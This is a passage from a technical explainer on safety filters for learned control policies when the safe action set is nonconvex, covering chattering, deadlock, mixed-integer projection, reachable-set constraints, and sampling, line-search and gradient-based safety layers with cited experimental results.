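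The solvers for several constraints do not work on this set because they require an action that satisfies every constraint. The vehicle's command has to satisfy either u ≤ −0.3 or u ≥ 0.5, and no command satisfies both. The solvers can handle the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it, but the hull is the whole range from −1 to 1, so it permits every command, including those that hit the obstacle.

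### Where nonconvexity comes from

Obstacles are the most familiar source of nonconvex safe sets. A point lies outside a polygon if it is beyond at least one of the sides, so the free space is a union of half-spaces instead of an intersection. Requiring the point to be beyond every side would give a convex set, but that set is empty if the polygon is bounded, as Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2026) note in *Convex Safety Filtering via Spectral Selection for Nonconvex Safe Sets*.

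An obstacle does not always make the safe *action* set nonconvex, however. For control-affine dynamics, the continuous-time barrier condition is linear in the action whatever the shape of the obstacle. A digital controller holds each action for a whole time step, so the discrete-time condition constrains the next state x′ instead:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

The discrete-time safety constraint becomes nonconvex near a round pillar. The continuous-time constraint stays convex there, but it does not guarantee safety between samples.

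Nonlinear dynamics can make the safe set nonconvex even when the limit itself is simple. Suppose a heater's power is the product of two commands and must not exceed 1. The commands (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both give a power of exactly 1, but their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), gives 1.56.

Equipment that switches on and off has a disconnected action set even when there is no obstacle. For example, a pump that is either off or running at 30% to 100% of its capacity has the action set {0} ∪ [0.3, 1]. Radio networks also combine discrete and continuous variables. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a transmitter chooses a beam and a channel from a list and then sets its power continuously.

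### Why the correction has to jump

Any other rule that leaves safe commands unchanged would also produce a jump. Suppose a continuous function φ turns every command in [−1, 1] into a safe one and leaves safe commands unchanged. Its outputs include −0.3 and 0.5, because both are safe. A continuous function maps an interval onto an interval, so the outputs must also include 0.1. But 0.1 is unsafe, so no such φ exists.

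The same argument holds in any number of dimensions. The set of possible actions is connected, meaning that it does not split into separate pieces, and a continuous function maps a connected set onto a connected set. The outputs of φ would be exactly the safe actions, so the safe action set would have to be connected too. An ordinary neural network is continuous, so it cannot be trained to reproduce the correction exactly either. If it leaves safe actions unchanged, it must output unsafe actions for some proposals in the gap.

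A hole in the safe action set has the same effect, even if the set is in one piece. Consider a drone that chooses a horizontal and a vertical flight direction and has a balloon straight ahead. The blocked directions form a disc surrounded by safe ones. A closed loop of safe directions around the disc can shrink gradually to a point if it may pass through blocked directions. Applying a continuous φ at every stage would shrink the same loop to a point using safe directions only, which is impossible because the loop would have to cross the disc. This is the no-retraction theorem.

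A dent in the safe set is less serious. Suppose a robot may use any velocity in the box [−1, 1]² except those with both components positive. Projection still jumps, sending (0.50, 0.51) to (0, 0.51) but (0.51, 0.50) to (0.51, 0). Subtracting the smaller component from both components of each unsafe velocity instead gives (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0). This rule is continuous and leaves safe velocities unchanged, but the corrections are longer, about 0.71 instead of 0.5. When the set has separate pieces or a hole, every rule must either jump somewhere or change some actions that were already safe.

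### Chattering and deadlock

If the steering policy's output hovers around 0.1, a little sensor noise can make the executed command flip between −0.3 and 0.5. *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes a related kind of *chattering*, which can also occur with a convex set. The policy approaches a boundary, the layer pushes the system back, and the cycle repeats, so the input alternates between proposed and corrected actions. According to the paper, a layer's guarantee depends on a model and its error bounds, which may not hold for rapid input changes that nobody tested when fitting the model. Large corrections can make this worse.

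Flipping between sides is also dangerous if the vehicle responds too slowly to follow each flip. It will then respond roughly to the average command, and the average of −0.3 and 0.5 is 0.1, which leads into the obstacle. Each command is safe only if the vehicle follows it for long enough.

The opposite failure is *deadlock*, in which the system stops in front of an obstacle and never completes its task. It can occur even when every correction is a convex problem with a unique solution. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) demonstrates this for a point whose velocity is controlled directly and which must reach the origin while avoiding one round obstacle. The controller is a QP that combines the barrier condition with a relaxed condition for reaching the target. In simulation, a path that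 starts at (4, 4), well away from the obstacle, fails to reach the origin.

In their example, the obstacle has radius 1.5 and its centre at (0, 3). The policy proposes the velocity (−6x₁, −x₂), the steepest-descent direction of V = 3x₁² + ½x₂². At the top of the obstacle, (0, 4.5), this velocity is (0, −4.5). It is directed straight into the obstacle, so a plain safety layer removes all of it and the point stops.

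If the point is pushed slightly sideways, it returns to the top and stays stuck. At a distance x₁ from the centre line, the policy pulls it back at a speed of 6x₁. The obstacle's edge slopes there, which turns part of the downward velocity into sideways motion away from the centre line, at a speed of 4.5x₁/1.5 = 3x₁. The pull back is stronger. If the policy had proposed (−x₁, −x₂) instead, the pull would be only x₁ and the point would slide round the obstacle. Two policies can therefore have the same target and the same safety layer, yet one reaches the target and the other gets stuck.

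Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, prove that for their type of filter these unwanted resting points always lie on the boundary of the safe set, at places that do not depend on the choice of barrier function h or of α. For a system with a two-dimensional state and a bounded obstacle, they show that under their conditions there is an odd number of these points, 2l − 1, of which l are saddle points. A saddle point traps only the rare paths that approach from exactly the right direction, so if there is only one resting point, the system gets past the obstacle from nearly every starting state. If there are three, one is stable and traps the system from a whole region of starting states. The paper also gives an example of a nonconvex obstacle for which stable resting points exist whatever stabilising controller the filter corrects.

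The reason is again topological. Matias and Silvestre (2025, *Hybrid Lyapunov and Barrier Function-Based Control with Stabilization Guarantees*) point out that under a continuous controller, the region from which a system reaches its target has the same topology as the whole space. That region cannot contain the entire edge of a bounded obstacle. A continuous controller therefore fails to reach the target from at least some starting states, and in practice the aim is to make those states rare or to add a deliberate switch.

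### Committing to one side

A simple way to prevent chattering between sides is to store the last choice. Suppose the steering layer changes sides only when the other side is nearer by more than 0.2. After going left, it then switches only for proposals above 0.2, and after going right, only for proposals below 0. Noise around 0.1 no longer causes chattering. The longest correction rises from 0.4 to 0.5, and the command still jumps by 0.8 when the layer switches.

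A stricter layer could allow only actions in the left piece until the vehicle has passed the obstacle. It executes the smaller of u and −0.3, which is continuous in u, but changes a safe proposal of 0.5 by 0.8. A layer that keeps only the largest convex piece of the safe action set would make the same choice every time, because the left piece is longer. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad mention convex inner approximations of this kind for cases where computing the exact set is too difficult. The approximation must lie inside the safe set, because a convex set that only resembles it could include part of the gap.

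Paredes Salazar and colleagues choose a side from the current state instead of the proposal. For a polygon with sides aᵢ·x = bᵢ, the quantity aᵢ·x − bᵢ shows how far the system is beyond side i. At each step, the layer selects the side with the largest value and requires

aᵢ·x′ − bᵢ ≥ (1 − γ)(aᵢ·x − bᵢ).

If the next position is linear in the action, this is one linear constraint per obstacle, so the layer again solves a small QP. The chosen value can shrink by at most a fraction γ per step, so it never becomes negative. The system remains safe when the chosen side changes, because the next step starts from whichever side has the largest value then. However, between changes the layer forbids every action that would pass the obstacle by crossing to another side within one step.

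In a simulation of a point mass steering past two obstacles, the QP took 1.9 milliseconds on average. An older condition that constrains all the sides together took 92 milliseconds, but it ran on different solver software, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraint. Both filters avoided the obstacles, on paths that differed by centimetres. The slowest QP took 55 milliseconds, longer than the controller's 10-millisecond time step. The simulation set no limit on acceleration. With γ = 0.2, the value it used, a point moving straight at a wall at 1 metre per second is allowed to keep that speed until it is about 5 centimetres away, and must then brake at roughly twice the acceleration of gravity. The proof assumes that an action satisfying the constraints exists, and the paper does not settle whether one exists when there are several obstacles.

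*Computing Safe Control Inputs using Discrete-Time Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2025) presents a related method that finds the nearest point of each convex obstacle and draws a separating plane there, which the next state must not cross. In simulation, this method tracked the target and avoided obstacles about as well as solving the nonconvex problem did, in less than a tenth of the total running time.

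Choosing a side in this way does not prevent deadlock. A robot facing a flat wall is furthest beyond the wall's near side, so the layer selects that side, and a policy that heads straight for a target behind the wall stops in front of the wall. Matias and Silvestre therefore pair each choice of side with a temporary target. They enclose the obstacle in a convex polytope, steer the system to a point from which it can move beyond the next side, and then switch both the side and the target. The last target is the real one, and the method reaches it from every safe starting state. The controller therefore does part of the planning, unlike a layer that only corrects actions.

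Reis and colleagues instead rotate the function V as the system approaches an obstacle, so that its slope never points straight into the edge. This removes the resting point in their simulations, but Matias and Silvestre note that it does not guarantee reaching the target from every starting point and may cause oscillations. A third option is to change the policy. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) trains the policy together with its filter in a workspace with five elliptical obstacles. Training eliminated the initial policy's stable resting points, which were near a corner and at the edges of two obstacles.

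*Safety-Critical Control of Discontinuous Systems with Nonsmooth Safe Sets* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2024) shows that, for safe sets built from unions and intersections, enforcing only the constraints active at the current point is generally unsafe when the system is discontinuous. The paper's controller also accounts for inactive constraints, using functions that let the state move from one component of the safe set to another.

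### Mixed-integer correction

A mixed-integer program considers all the pieces together. It adds variables that can only be 0 or 1, one for each alternative, and lets the solver choose among them along with the action. The steering problem has two alternatives, so a single variable z can represent both:

minimise (u − u₀)² subject to

u ≤ −0.3 + Mz,
u ≥ 0.5 − M(1 − z),
−1 ≤ u ≤ 1 and z ∈ {0, 1}.

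With z = 0, the first constraint is u ≤ −0.3, and the second excludes nothing if 0.5 − M ≤ −1, so M must be at least 1.5. With z = 1, the second constraint is u ≥ 0.5, and the first excludes nothing if M is at least 1.3. M = 1.5 therefore works for both values of z in this encoding, which is called *big-M*.

M can be too small or too large. With M = 1, choosing the left side would also impose u ≥ −0.5, and the layer would change a safe command of −0.8. A very large M causes errors because solvers accept a value of z that is close enough to a whole number, often within 0.00001. If M is 10,000, then z = 0.00001 relaxes the first constraint to u ≤ −0.2, and the layer may execute a command that hits the obstacle. It is best to compute the smallest valid M for each constraint from the actuator limits, and to check the returned action against the original constraints.

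Solvers usually use *branch and bound*. They first let z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary QP. For a proposal of 0.11, setting z = 0.5 gives the constraints −0.25 ≤ u ≤ 0.45, so the proposal is feasible in this relaxed problem and the squared distance is zero. The relaxed distance is a lower bound on the true one, but here the bound is uninformative because the relaxed problem allows the whole convex hull. The solver then branches on z. Fixing z = 0 gives u = −0.3 and a squared distance of 0.168, and fixing z = 1 gives u = 0.5 and a squared distance of 0.152, so the solution is u = 0.5.

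With many binary variables, the solver saves work by discarding branches. If the smallest distance from the proposed action in a branch's relaxed problem is already greater than in the best complete solution so far, that branch can't contain a better one. When the search finishes, the solver has proved that its action is the nearest in any piece, up to its tolerances. A local solver for nonconvex problems gives no such proof. It may return a safe action that isn't the nearest or, as Paredes Salazar and colleagues warn, one that violates the constraint.

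The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of obstacles. Ten four-sided obstacles give 4¹⁰, or about a million, and each further one multiplies this by four. Branch and bound usually examines very few of these combinations, but this isn't guaranteed in the worst case.

*Probabilistic Safety under Arbitrary Disturbance Distributions using Piecewise-Affine Control Barrier Functions* (Teuwen, Schuurmans and Patrinos, 2025) measured how much the exact search gains over picking a side by rule. A simulated robot followed a path through 13 irregular polygons under random disturbances, and the safety layer tightened each constraint to allow for them. The exact version solved a mixed-integer QP with the big-M encoding. The approximate version picked, for each polygon, the side that the robot was furthest beyond, and solved an ordinary QP. If that QP had no solution, it tried other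 sides, starting with the polygon whose constraint looked hardest to meet. It usually found a solution within one or two attempts.

Over 4,500 steps, the exact version took 7.3 milliseconds on average and 44.6 at most. The approximate version took 5.4 and 17.3, again with a different solver. It therefore saved the most time on the slowest steps, which determine whether the layer can meet a fixed control deadline. When the layer made a substantial correction, the two versions gave practically the same objective value in 90% of cases. In the worst case, the squared correction from the approximate version was almost 18 times the best possible, so the correction was about four times as long. These results support using the simple rule by default for scattered obstacles, and the exact search when the rule finds nothing or makes an unusually large correction.

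### Constraints from reachable sets

In the steering example, the blocked interval was given. For a nonlinear system subject to disturbances, finding the blocked actions is most of the task. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) computes them from *reachable sets*. A reachable set contains every state the system could be in at a given time, for any permitted action and any disturbance within known bounds.

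The method computes a reachable set that shows which action leads where, whereas an ordinary reachable set would show only that some action leads to a collision. It adds the action to the state as a quantity held constant over the planning horizon, and encloses the resulting reachable set in a *polynomial zonotope*, a set described by a polynomial in two groups of variables. One group, α, determines the action. The other, β, covers disturbances and approximation error, and each β ranges from −1 to 1.

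For the steering vehicle, suppose its sideways position when it reaches the obstacle is y = u + 0.05β, and the obstacle extends from −0.25 to 0.45. Passing on the left requires u + 0.05β ≤ −0.25 for every β, and the worst case, β = 1, gives u ≤ −0.3. Passing on the right requires u + 0.05β ≥ 0.45 for every β, and the worst case, β = −1, gives u ≥ 0.5. The disturbance therefore widens the blocked interval by 0.05 at each end.

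In the general method, an obstacle with s sides gives s alternative conditions on α, at least one of which must hold. The layer pushes each side outwards by the largest effect β can have on it, then substitutes the polynomial for the state. It repeats this for every obstacle and every short time interval in which the reachable set touches that obstacle, and the action must satisfy at least one condition for each such pair. Binary variables select the conditions, and the program minimises the squared distance from the proposed α.

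With nonlinear dynamics, the conditions are polynomials in α, and the program can be slow to solve. The linear simplification encloses each polynomial zonotope in an ordinary zonotope, which is linear in α. If the program also measures distance as the sum of absolute differences, it becomes a mixed-integer linear program. Every action it returns satisfies the original conditions, but it rejects some safe actions because the enclosure is larger than the original set. The layer can reject fewer safe actions by testing the proposal against the polynomial conditions first and using the simplified ones only if the proposal fails.

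Further measures save time or widen the choice of actions. The layer can merge nearly identical conditions from neighbouring time intervals, and engineers can compute the reachable sets in advance. One constant action over the whole horizon is very restrictive, so the layer can plan several successive actions, execute only the beginning, and plan again. Kochdumper and colleagues tested the method on four systems:

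| Test | Horizon | Conditions on the action | Average solve time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real model racing car | 2 s | Linearised | 0.14 s | Avoided an obstacle that the policy alone hit |
| 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios | 0.8 s | Linearised | 0.043 s | Collisions fell from 10 to 0 |
| Planar quadrotor, simulated | 0.5 s | Polynomial, convex safe region | 0.004 s | No violations in training or use |
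| Quadrotor in 100 simulated tunnels | 3 s | Linearised | Not given | Average correction of 1.13 m/s, against 1.22 for a sampling method |

In the traffic test, the largest, the car reached its goal in 1,925 scenarios with the layer and 1,907 without it, so the layer did not make the policy less effective. Merging similar conditions cut the average solve time to 0.035 seconds, but the car reached its goal in one fewer scenario. The policy alone collided in only 0.5% of scenarios, so the evidence that the layer prevents collisions comes from ten cases. The formal guarantee also depends on predictions that assume other drivers obey the traffic rules. In 75 scenarios, the car with the layer neither collided nor reached its goal.

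The fastest solve time, 0.004 seconds, was for a problem with a convex safe region, so the program had no binary variables. The racing car's 0.14 seconds is a better guide to how long either-or choices take on a small onboard processor. At its top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the car travels 7 centimetres in that time. To account for this delay, the paper's method reserves a fixed time for the computation, predicts where the system could be when that time is up, and plans from there.

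In the planar quadrotor test, the path the policy had to follow ran partly through a forbidden region. A policy trained with the layer converged after 400,000 steps, as did one trained without constraints. A policy trained with a penalty for violations took 2 million steps and still entered the region afterwards.

In the tunnel test, the mixed-integer layer and one that samples candidate actions at random corrected the same trained policy. The mixed-integer corrections were about 7% smaller on average, a modest gain for an exact search, although the two methods also computed their reachable sets differently. Both layers intervened on 5,078 of 5,760 steps, so the quadrotor rarely executed the policy's own action. Kochdumper and colleagues argue that smaller corrections make the policy more likely to complete its task, but the test did not measure task completion.

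The layer can fail to find a safe action even when one exists, because it is conservative in several ways. It encloses the reachable sets instead of computing them exactly, estimates the approximation error for all actions together, enlarges the obstacles and fixes the form of the control law in advance. Finer time steps and more flexible control laws make it less conservative but take more computation. The basic guarantee covers only the planning horizon, after which the system may have no safe way to continue.

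### When the nearest side is the wrong side

An exact solver finds the nearest safe action, but as with a convex set, that action need not be the best one. When the safe set has separate pieces, the loss from projection can be large, because the choice of piece may determine whether the system reaches its goal. For example, projecting a proposal of 0.09 sends the steering vehicle left even if the left side is a dead end. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad recommend optimising the learned value function directly over the safe actions.

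Binary variables make this direct optimisation possible for a common type of neural network, in which each unit outputs y = max(0, x) for input x. The constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ Mz and y ≤ x + M(1 − z) reproduce this function exactly when z is 0 or 1 and M is large enough. *A Constraint Enforcement Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2023) encodes a whole value network this way to schedule energy storage. After training, it discards the policy network and uses a mixed-integer program to find the action with the highest predicted value that meets the operating constraints. The program needs up to one binary variable per hidden unit, so larger networks slow it down. If the network's value predictions are wrong, the selected action will still meet the constraints but may be a poor one.

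When the discrete part of the action has only a few options, the layer can check each one. A pump that can be on or off, for example, needs only two checks. The wireless method first removes every beam or channel choice for which no power setting would satisfy the constraints. It then takes the remaining choice with the highest learned value after setting the power, or occasionally a random one to explore.

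Another approach is to let the policy propose several manoeuvres. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, combine four parking policies, each for a different parking space, into a set of weighted candidate paths. Their filter treats the candidates as peaks of a probability distribution and searches for the safe path with the highest density under the whole distribution. If a wall blocks the candidate with the largest weight, the filter can move to another without a separate switching rule.

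They tested it in 100 simulated scenarios, half of which had a wall across the side that the policy initially preferred. With a filter that corrected only the heaviest candidate, the car never hit the wall but stopped there in all 50 of those scenarios. With the new filter, the car reached a parking space in 98 scenarios with a one-second horizon and 99 with a two-second horizon, without any collisions. Correcting all four candidates separately and choosing the one with the best predicted short-term reward was less successful, because the car could also stop at the wall. The new filter uses a local solver, so it does not guarantee the best path, and in the one failure with the two-second horizon the car stalled at the edge of an obstacle. The comparison also favours a filter that can change destination, since parking in any of the four spaces counted as success.

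With only one destination, the system may need to look much further ahead. A robot inside a U-shaped enclosure has to move away from its target before it can approach it, and no correction that stays close to a proposed forward action will make it do so. *Long-Horizon Geometry-Aware Navigation among Polytopes via MILP-MPC and Minkowski-Based CBFs* (Chen, Ghori and colleagues, 2026) uses a mixed-integer planner for this decision, treating the robot as a point to make a long horizon computationally practical. A barrier-function filter then corrects each action using the robot's exact shape. In simulated U-shaped and maze-like environments, the combination reduced the trapping that occurs with the filter alone.

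## Finding a safe action by sampling or local search

Exact search over a nonconvex set needs the constraint as a formula, but many safety layers have only a function that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The function may be a simulator that predicts the next state, or a *safety critic*, a neural network that predicts the worst future violation after an action. The layer can use it to test any single action but can't get the whole safe action set from it directly. Binary variables can encode a small critic, as they did for the energy-storage value network, but a large network needs too many of them, and a simulator usually doesn't expose equations to encode.

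The layer therefore has to try actions. In the simplest procedure, it

1. tests the proposed action and executes it if it passes;
2. otherwise draws N candidate actions at random;
3. discards the candidates that fail the test;
4. executes the remaining candidate nearest to the proposal.

Sampling works for a safe set of any shape, and a graphics processor can test the candidate actions in parallel. The corrections can also be close to optimal. In the tunnel test of Kochdumper and colleagues, they were only slightly longer than those from the exact search.

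### How often sampling misses

If a fraction p of the actions is safe, N independent uniform random draws are all unsafe with probability (1 − p)^N.

| Safe fraction of actions | Chance that 100 draws all miss | Draws needed for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 29 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| Half of each of 29 dimensions | Almost 100% | About 1.6 billion |

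The last row could describe a humanoid robot with 29 joints. Half the range of each joint command is safe, but the safe fraction of the whole action space is only 0.5²⁹, or about 2 in a billion.

A failed search therefore does not prove that no safe action exists. After 100 failed draws, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that no more than about 3% of actions are safe. The layer should report "none found" rather than "infeasible", which an exact solver can prove.

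Errors in the test matter more when safe actions are rare. If 1% of actions are safe and all of them pass, but the critic also wrongly passes 2% of the unsafe ones, about two thirds of the passing candidates are unsafe. Drawing more candidates does not change that share. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) gives a reason to expect such errors. A critic's training data usually come from a policy that only tries to stay safe, so they include few of the task-directed actions near the proposal that the critic must evaluate in a filter. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) uses a more cautious test. Its critic predicts a distribution of safety values, and the filter averages the worst part of that distribution instead of using the overall mean.

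Random candidates can also cause chattering. If the steering policy keeps proposing 0.1, the safe commands −0.3 and 0.5 are equally near, so the layer may switch sides from step to step depending on which side has the closer draw. Adding the previously executed action to the candidates does not prevent this switching, because a new draw on the other side may be slightly nearer. The layer also needs a rule that favours the side it chose last.

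### Searching along lines

A ray in a random direction from the proposed action is more likely to cross the safe set than a random point is to land in it. Suppose the safe actions form a disc of radius 0.1 in the box [−1, 1]², centred 0.5 from the proposed action. The disc covers 0.8% of the box, but 6.4% of the directions from the proposed action lead through it.

*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) builds a safety layer on such a search. The layer needs a function that predicts the next state. It also needs a *safety index* φ, which is zero or negative in the states where the layer tries to keep the system. An action passes if φ at the predicted next state is at most max(φ − η, 0), where φ is the current value and η is a nonnegative constant. The system therefore either reaches a state with φ ≤ 0 or reduces φ by at least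 η.

When the proposal fails, the layer draws n random directions from it. Along each direction it

1. takes a small step and tests the action there;
2. doubles the step after every unsafe action, until it reaches a safe action or leaves the actuator limits;
3. drops the direction if it left the limits;
4. otherwise bisects between the last unsafe action and the safe one until they are closer than a tolerance ε, and keeps the safe end.

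It then executes the nearest of the actions it kept. The step length has to be reset to its starting value for each new direction, but the published pseudocode omits this reset.

Suppose the proposed command for the steering vehicle is 0.3 and the first step is 0.1. To the left, the layer tests 0.2, 0 and −0.4. Only −0.4 is safe, and bisection between 0 and −0.4 leads to −0.3. To the right, the layer tests 0.4 and 0.6, and bisection leads to 0.5. The layer executes 0.5, the closer of the two, which is the exact answer. Doubling the step can also skip a safe region. From a proposal of −0.25, the search to the right tests −0.15, 0.05 and 0.45, then jumps to 1.25, which is outside the limits. The layer then abandons that direction, even though every command from 0.5 to 1 is safe.

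If every direction fails, the layer starts a second phase. It tests a regular grid of actions, making the grid finer until it finds one safe action, the *anchor*. It then searches from the proposal towards the anchor, starting with the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along. If this search finds no safe action, the layer searches back from the anchor. Its first step reaches the three-quarter point, which the earlier search found unsafe, so the layer can bisect between that point and the anchor. The second phase therefore always returns a safe action once it has found an anchor.

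### What the guarantee rests on

Finding the anchor requires the safe action set to contain a small cube, so that a grid with spacing below the cube's side has a point inside it. The proof assumes that any nonempty set contains such a cube, but a single point or a line segment does not. The search is also finite but can be very large. If the cube's side is a tenth of the range in each of 12 dimensions, the grid needs about 10¹² points.

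The proof that a safe action exists covers a robot avoiding obstacles in two dimensions. It assumes that the robot can produce every combination of acceleration and turning rate within its bounds, and that at most one obstacle is critical at any time. The second assumption is similar to the one behind the one-constraint formula. The search can handle several critical obstacles at once, but the proof does not guarantee that a safe action exists in that case.

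The second phase also gives a weaker guarantee than a projection. It returns a boundary point on the line between the proposal and the anchor. Zhao and colleagues call this point a local optimum, but a small move along the boundary may bring it closer to the proposal.

The layer must predict an action's effect over the system's full time step. In a toy example with steps of 0.01 seconds, one version of the layer tested actions over only 0.00001 seconds, as if time were continuous, and the safety index jumped to a large positive value partway through the run. When the layer tested actions over the full 0.01 seconds, the index fell steadily until it was below zero.

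### Results of the line search

The main experiments used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. In eight set-ups, a robot with a two-dimensional action had to reach a goal or push a box to it, with either one or four hazards or pillars in the way. The line search layer prevented all violations, including during training, and the robot earned between 73% and 108% of the unconstrained learner's reward. The lowest figure came from pushing a box among four hazards. With the linear layer of Dalal and colleagues, the violation cost was between 69% and 108% of the unconstrained learner's.

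The layer tested each action by running the benchmark's own simulator one step ahead and then resetting it, so its predictions contained no model error. The result supports the search and the safety index, but does not show how the layer would perform with a learned model of a real robot.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the first phase found a safe action, over 200 runs on a one-hazard task, and compared the simple robot with a four-legged one whose action has 12 dimensions. The times are for testing the directions one after another.

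| Directions | Success, 2 dimensions | Time (s) | Success, 12 dimensions | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.2% | 0.023 | 80.2% | 0.068 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.038 | 90.3% | 0.116 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.076 | 92.5% | 0.228 |
| 20 | 100% | 0.160 | 98.1% | 0.461 |
| 100 | 100% | 0.737 | 100% | 2.190 |

The simple robot succeeded in every run with five directions, while the four-legged one still had some misses with 20. Zhao and colleagues settled on 10 directions for the first and 20 for the second, and conclude that the computation needed for the search does not have to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But adding directions helped the four-legged robot less than expected. Three directions missed in 19.8% of runs. If draws were independent and every state equally difficult, 20 directions would miss in about 0.002%, but they missed in 1.9%. Probably a few states have very few safe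 directions and account for most of the misses. Estimating the miss rate from the average safe fraction therefore makes it look too low, and a builder should measure misses in the difficult states separately.

More directions also improve the correction. On a task with four hazards, the robot earned 26% less reward with three directions than with ten, and the benefit levelled off beyond ten. Simulation took about 98% of the computing time, so a faster learned model would help, though it would introduce its own errors. In a synthetic problem where half of each dimension was safe, parallel computing kept the search time almost constant as the number of directions grew exponentially. This works only while there are enough processors for all the directions.

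If the layer has a fallback action, it can use that as the anchor and skip the grid. *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* samples actions between the proposal and the fallback and requires the critic's value to be at least β times the fallback's value, with β below 1. As long as the fallback's value is positive, the fallback itself passes, so the search always finds an acceptable action. The search covers only the line between the two actions, so it misses any better action elsewhere.

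### Following the gradient of a safety critic

A neural network also provides a slope, which shows how to change the action to reduce the predicted violation. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses this slope in its Unrolling Safety Layer. A critic Q_c(s, a) predicts the discounted total of future costs, where each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and an action passes if Q_c is at most δ = 0.1. Because this limits the expected total rather than the worst case, an action with a 10% chance of an immediate violation and no later risk would still pass.

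Write v(a) = max(0, Q_c(s, a) − δ) for the amount by which an action fails. The layer starts at the proposal and repeats

a ← a − η∇v(a)/‖∇v(a)‖∞,

where ‖·‖∞ is the size of the largest component. With η = 0.05, the component with the steepest slope changes by exactly 0.05 per step. The layer stops when v reaches zero, or after K = 20 steps. No component can therefore change by more than 1, which is half of its range from −1 to 1, and a proposal that needs a larger correction stays unsafe. For a single linear constraint, the action moves at a right angle to the boundary, as in the one-constraint formula, but may go up to one step too far.

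The policy also learns to avoid violations, through a penalty on the same critic. The table gives the percentage of unsafe steps after training on five simulated tasks.

| Task | Unrolling Safety Layer | Linear layer of Dalal and colleagues | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot with a speed limit | 0.63% | 12.73% | 95.34% |
| Balancing a pole with a limit on rotation speed | 0.00% | 6.98% | 12.89% |
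| Quadrotor following a path | 0.17% | 18.79% | 48.40% |
| Robot arm pushing a cube past an obstacle | 0.17% | 6.28% | 12.56% |
| Driving in traffic | 0.85% | 2.59% | 3.81% |

Most of the improvement came from the policy's training. On the speed-limit task, the penalty alone reduced unsafe steps to 5.05%, while descent alone, applied to a policy trained without the penalty, left 38.87% of steps unsafe. Using both reduced unsafe steps to 0.63%. On the quadrotor task, either one alone left less than 1% of steps unsafe. However, the paper's two tables give different rates for the same unconstrained policy on this task, 24% and 48%. Adding this layer to an existing policy will probably give results closer to those for descent alone, especially if the policy's proposed actions are far from safe.

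The layer took 2.5 milliseconds per action, or 400 actions per second, compared with 0.5 milliseconds for the policy alone. On the speed-limit task, five descent steps were usually enough.

### Where descent gets stuck

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the steps may not reach even a local optimum of the correction problem. One cause is a local minimum of the predicted violation. Suppose a vehicle faces two posts with a gap that is slightly too narrow, and the cost limit is 0.1. The critic predicts a cost of 0.3 for steering straight at the gap (u = 0), 0.8 for steering at either post (u = ±0.3), and 0.1 or less for passing outside them (|u| ≥ 0.6). If the proposed action is u = 0.12, every small step that lowers the predicted cost moves u towards 0. The layer stops near 0, where the cost is three times the limit, although u = 0.6 is safe. The two posts act as conflicting constraints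 because steering away from one means steering towards the other.

If the layer adds up several violations, their slopes can also cancel. When C1 requires a₁ ≤ 0.2 and C3 requires a₁ ≥ 0.6, the two violations sum to 0.4 everywhere between the limits. The slope there is zero, so descent stops wherever it enters that interval. No safe action exists in this case, but descent would also stop on a flat part of a critic's output when a safe action does exist.

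A search with a fixed step size can also jump back and forth over a narrow safe range without landing in it. If the safe values of a component run from 0.20 to 0.22 and the proposal is 0.88, steps of 0.05 bring it to 0.23, then 0.18, then 0.23 again, until the layer reaches its step limit. Halving the step whenever the slope changes sign would solve this.

A layer can combine descent with sampling by starting from several random actions as well as the proposed one, which makes the search less likely to get stuck in a local minimum. Whatever the method, the layer has to test the final action before executing it, because the search can end without finding a safe action.

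### Drawing from the policy until an action passes

Many policies output a probability distribution over actions, so the layer can draw from the policy itself, reject unsafe actions and draw again. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses this acceptance-rejection method. In its simplest version, the method executes the first safe action it draws. The accepted actions keep the same relative probabilities as under the policy, so the method does not push them towards the boundary of the safe set as projection does.

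The method assumes that every state has a safe action, but it doesn't require the safe set to be convex. If each action drawn from the policy passes the safety check with probability p, the method needs 1/p draws on average. For an untrained policy, p may be close to zero, and the loop could then run almost indefinitely. If the safe set is empty, the loop never ends. A working layer therefore needs a limit on the number of draws and a fallback for when it reaches that limit.

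Hung and colleagues raise the acceptance rate through training. They treat each rejected action as an extra experience in which the state stays the same and the policy receives a penalty. In one task, the two torques of a simulated arm must satisfy a₁² + a₂² ≤ 0.05. If each torque ranges from −1 to 1, only 3.9% of uniform draws would pass, whereas 98% of the trained policy's draws passed. Across eight tasks in robot control, network traffic and bike sharing, the average acceptance rate ranged from 72% to 100%. At 72%, an action would take about 1.4 draws on average if every state had the same rate, but the average rate can be this high even if almost every draw fails in a few states.

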